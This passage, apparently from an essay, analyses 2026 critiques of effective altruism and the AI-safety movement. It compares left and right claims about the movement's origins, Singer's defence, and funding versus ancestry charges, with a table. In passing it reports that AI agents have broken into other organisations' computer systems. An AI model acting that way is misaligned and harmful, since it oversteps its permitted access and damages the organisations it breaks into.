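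Religion was a common theme. Johnson (2026) wrote in *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy*, published in a newsletter about fascism, that the rationalists were awaiting a "Machine God", which some of them expected to save us and others to destroy us. This is close to what Gebru and Torres had argued, but Johnson is careless with the details. He says Eliezer Yudkowsky runs LessWrong, but Oliver Habryka does. He also describes effective altruism as spending money on asteroids and rogue AI instead of on saving poor people's lives, though the movement began by supporting charities that save poor people's lives and still does.

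Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, used ridicule. She imagined a world in which the government had left drones almost unregulated, and donors had ignored aviation engineers and paid graduates and bloggers to study whether superintelligent dogs might grow thumbs and fly drones at people. Her serious argument was for the engineering approach, in which experienced specialists study realistic accidents. The analogy is weak because, unlike dogs, AI systems have broken into computers, and developers are spending billions of dollars to make them more intelligent.

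In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, published in *The New Republic*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that rich people had taken up effective altruism because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. That may be true of some donors, but it explains less well why Ord, who chose to live on a modest allowance and give away the rest of his income, helped to found the movement.

### How the two uses compare

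Critics on the left and the right each chose to trace AI safety to the groups their own readers were most likely to dislike. Left-wing critics, who mostly wanted governments to act on discrimination, surveillance and working conditions, traced it to eugenicists and billionaires. Right-wing critics, who mostly wanted fewer rules, traced it to communists, globalists and people they thought cared too much about the welfare of foreigners and shrimp.

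The critics attacked different parts of the movement's history. The White House memo's complaint about foreigners concerns Peter Singer's principle that distance does not weaken our duty to help, and the complaint about eugenics concerns the transhumanists' wish to improve human beings. Both complaints can be true of a movement with several sources, but some of the charges are hard to reconcile. Johnson accused effective altruists of neglecting poor people abroad, while the memo's author accused them of putting those people before Americans.

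Both sides used the word "cult". Andreessen was using it by June 2023, and nothing suggests that he or Torres took it from the other, so they may have arrived at it independently. The charge concerns how a group treats its members, such as whether they can leave or disagree with its leaders. Torres was an insider who left and can give evidence about that, though effective altruists disagree with one another in public quite a lot. The charge doesn't settle whether a group is right about AI.

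The two sides also agreed that AI companies gain from talk of catastrophe. Gebru and Torres argue that such talk makes companies look powerful and responsible while they escape blame for their present products, whereas Sacks and Andreessen argue that it protects companies from competitors. The two sides' remedies are nearly opposite, so a legislator could accept all their claims about the movement's origins and still not know how to vote. Gebru wants companies to disclose their data and obtain consent, and Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, while Sacks wants states to stop regulating.

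There is no good evidence that the left's arguments helped the administration, though they may have made it harder for people worried about different harms to work together. Forlini reports a similar fear that the attacks could break up the emerging bipartisan agreement on AI rules. The two camps of critics did not divide strictly by party. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous.

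### Defenders pick their ancestors too

Singer answered the Department of War in October with *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026). He traced the movement from his thought experiment about a drowning child to a group of Oxford students who wanted to know what they owed to others. He added that GiveWell had directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives.

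Singer's history of effective altruists' giving is accurate, and a good answer to anyone who thinks they ignore the poor. But his history of the work on AI leaves out nearly everyone who mattered before the students became interested, including the Extropians and Yudkowsky. He credits the movement with warning "as far back as a decade ago" that AI might not follow our wishes, which makes the warning seem more recent and more respectable than it was.

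His best argument was that AI agents had recently broken into other organisations' systems, as people in the movement had said they might. That argument doesn't depend on the movement's origins. The break-ins support the general warning that AI may not do what we want, but not necessarily the prediction that it will wipe us out.

A speaker can choose which of a field's early influences to mention for effect without being dishonest. Two minutes is too short to describe everyone who influenced the field, and Turing did expect machines to take control. The choice becomes misleading when the speaker wants listeners to draw a conclusion that the full list would not support, such as that AI safety has always been mainstream science or that it is only a branch of charity.

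### Money is a different question

Many of the reports from these years mix two kinds of claim. A funding disclosure concerns who pays someone now, or who will pay them if a policy passes, and so whether they have an interest in giving a particular answer. A claim about ancestry concerns where their ideas came from. Some of the main examples separate fairly easily:

| Claim | Kind | What could follow from it |
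|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy paid for advisers in Congress | Funding | Congress could require disclosure or pay its own experts |
| Hendrycks had shares in a company that SB 1047 might have helped | Funding | He could sell or give up the shares, as he did |
| Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies | Funding | Readers should discount his assurances somewhat |
| Humans First began as a project of the Center for AI Safety | Both | Ask who funds it today |
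| The worry about AI came through effective altruism | Ancestry | Little, unless someone is relying on the movement's word |
| AI safety descends from eugenics | Ancestry | Check whether any eugenic aim survives in the policy |

People can address a conflict of interest by publishing their donors, selling shares or leaving a decision to someone else. An accusation about an idea's origins can be repeated indefinitely, because nobody can change where the idea came from. Kremer could say that her group took no money from Moskovitz, but no document could have satisfied a critic who thought the group's origin was enough to condemn it.

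A funding disclosure can show that someone had a reason to mislead, but not that they did. Jaan Tallinn, who has backed AI safety for many years, could make billions from his stake in Anthropic. According to Mathur, Tallinn said in September 2026 that he was "completely terrified" by the direction of the industry, and that he invested because of this fear and not for profit. His stake gives him a reason to want Anthropic to do well, but no obvious reason to frighten people about the whole industry, unless he expects fear to help Anthropic more than its rivals.

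By November some of the criticism had shifted from origins to funding. Jacob Davis's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, traced the movement's grants and concluded that they increasingly went to other effective altruists. Davis also reported the anger when Manifund, which raises money for the movement's projects, hired Caroline Ellison, who had been convicted of fraud with Bankman-Fried. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams 2026) argued that the movement had become too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead.

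Williams's charge is almost the reverse of the White House's. Sacks and the memo accused effective altruists of trying to hold the industry back, while Williams thinks their ties to the industry prevent them from stopping it. Outsiders could collect evidence about Williams's charge, which sets it apart from a dispute over whether someone belongs to a cult. They could find out which organisations and donors hold shares in Anthropic, then compare those shareholders' positions on laws that would cost the company money with the positions of safety groups that hold no shares.
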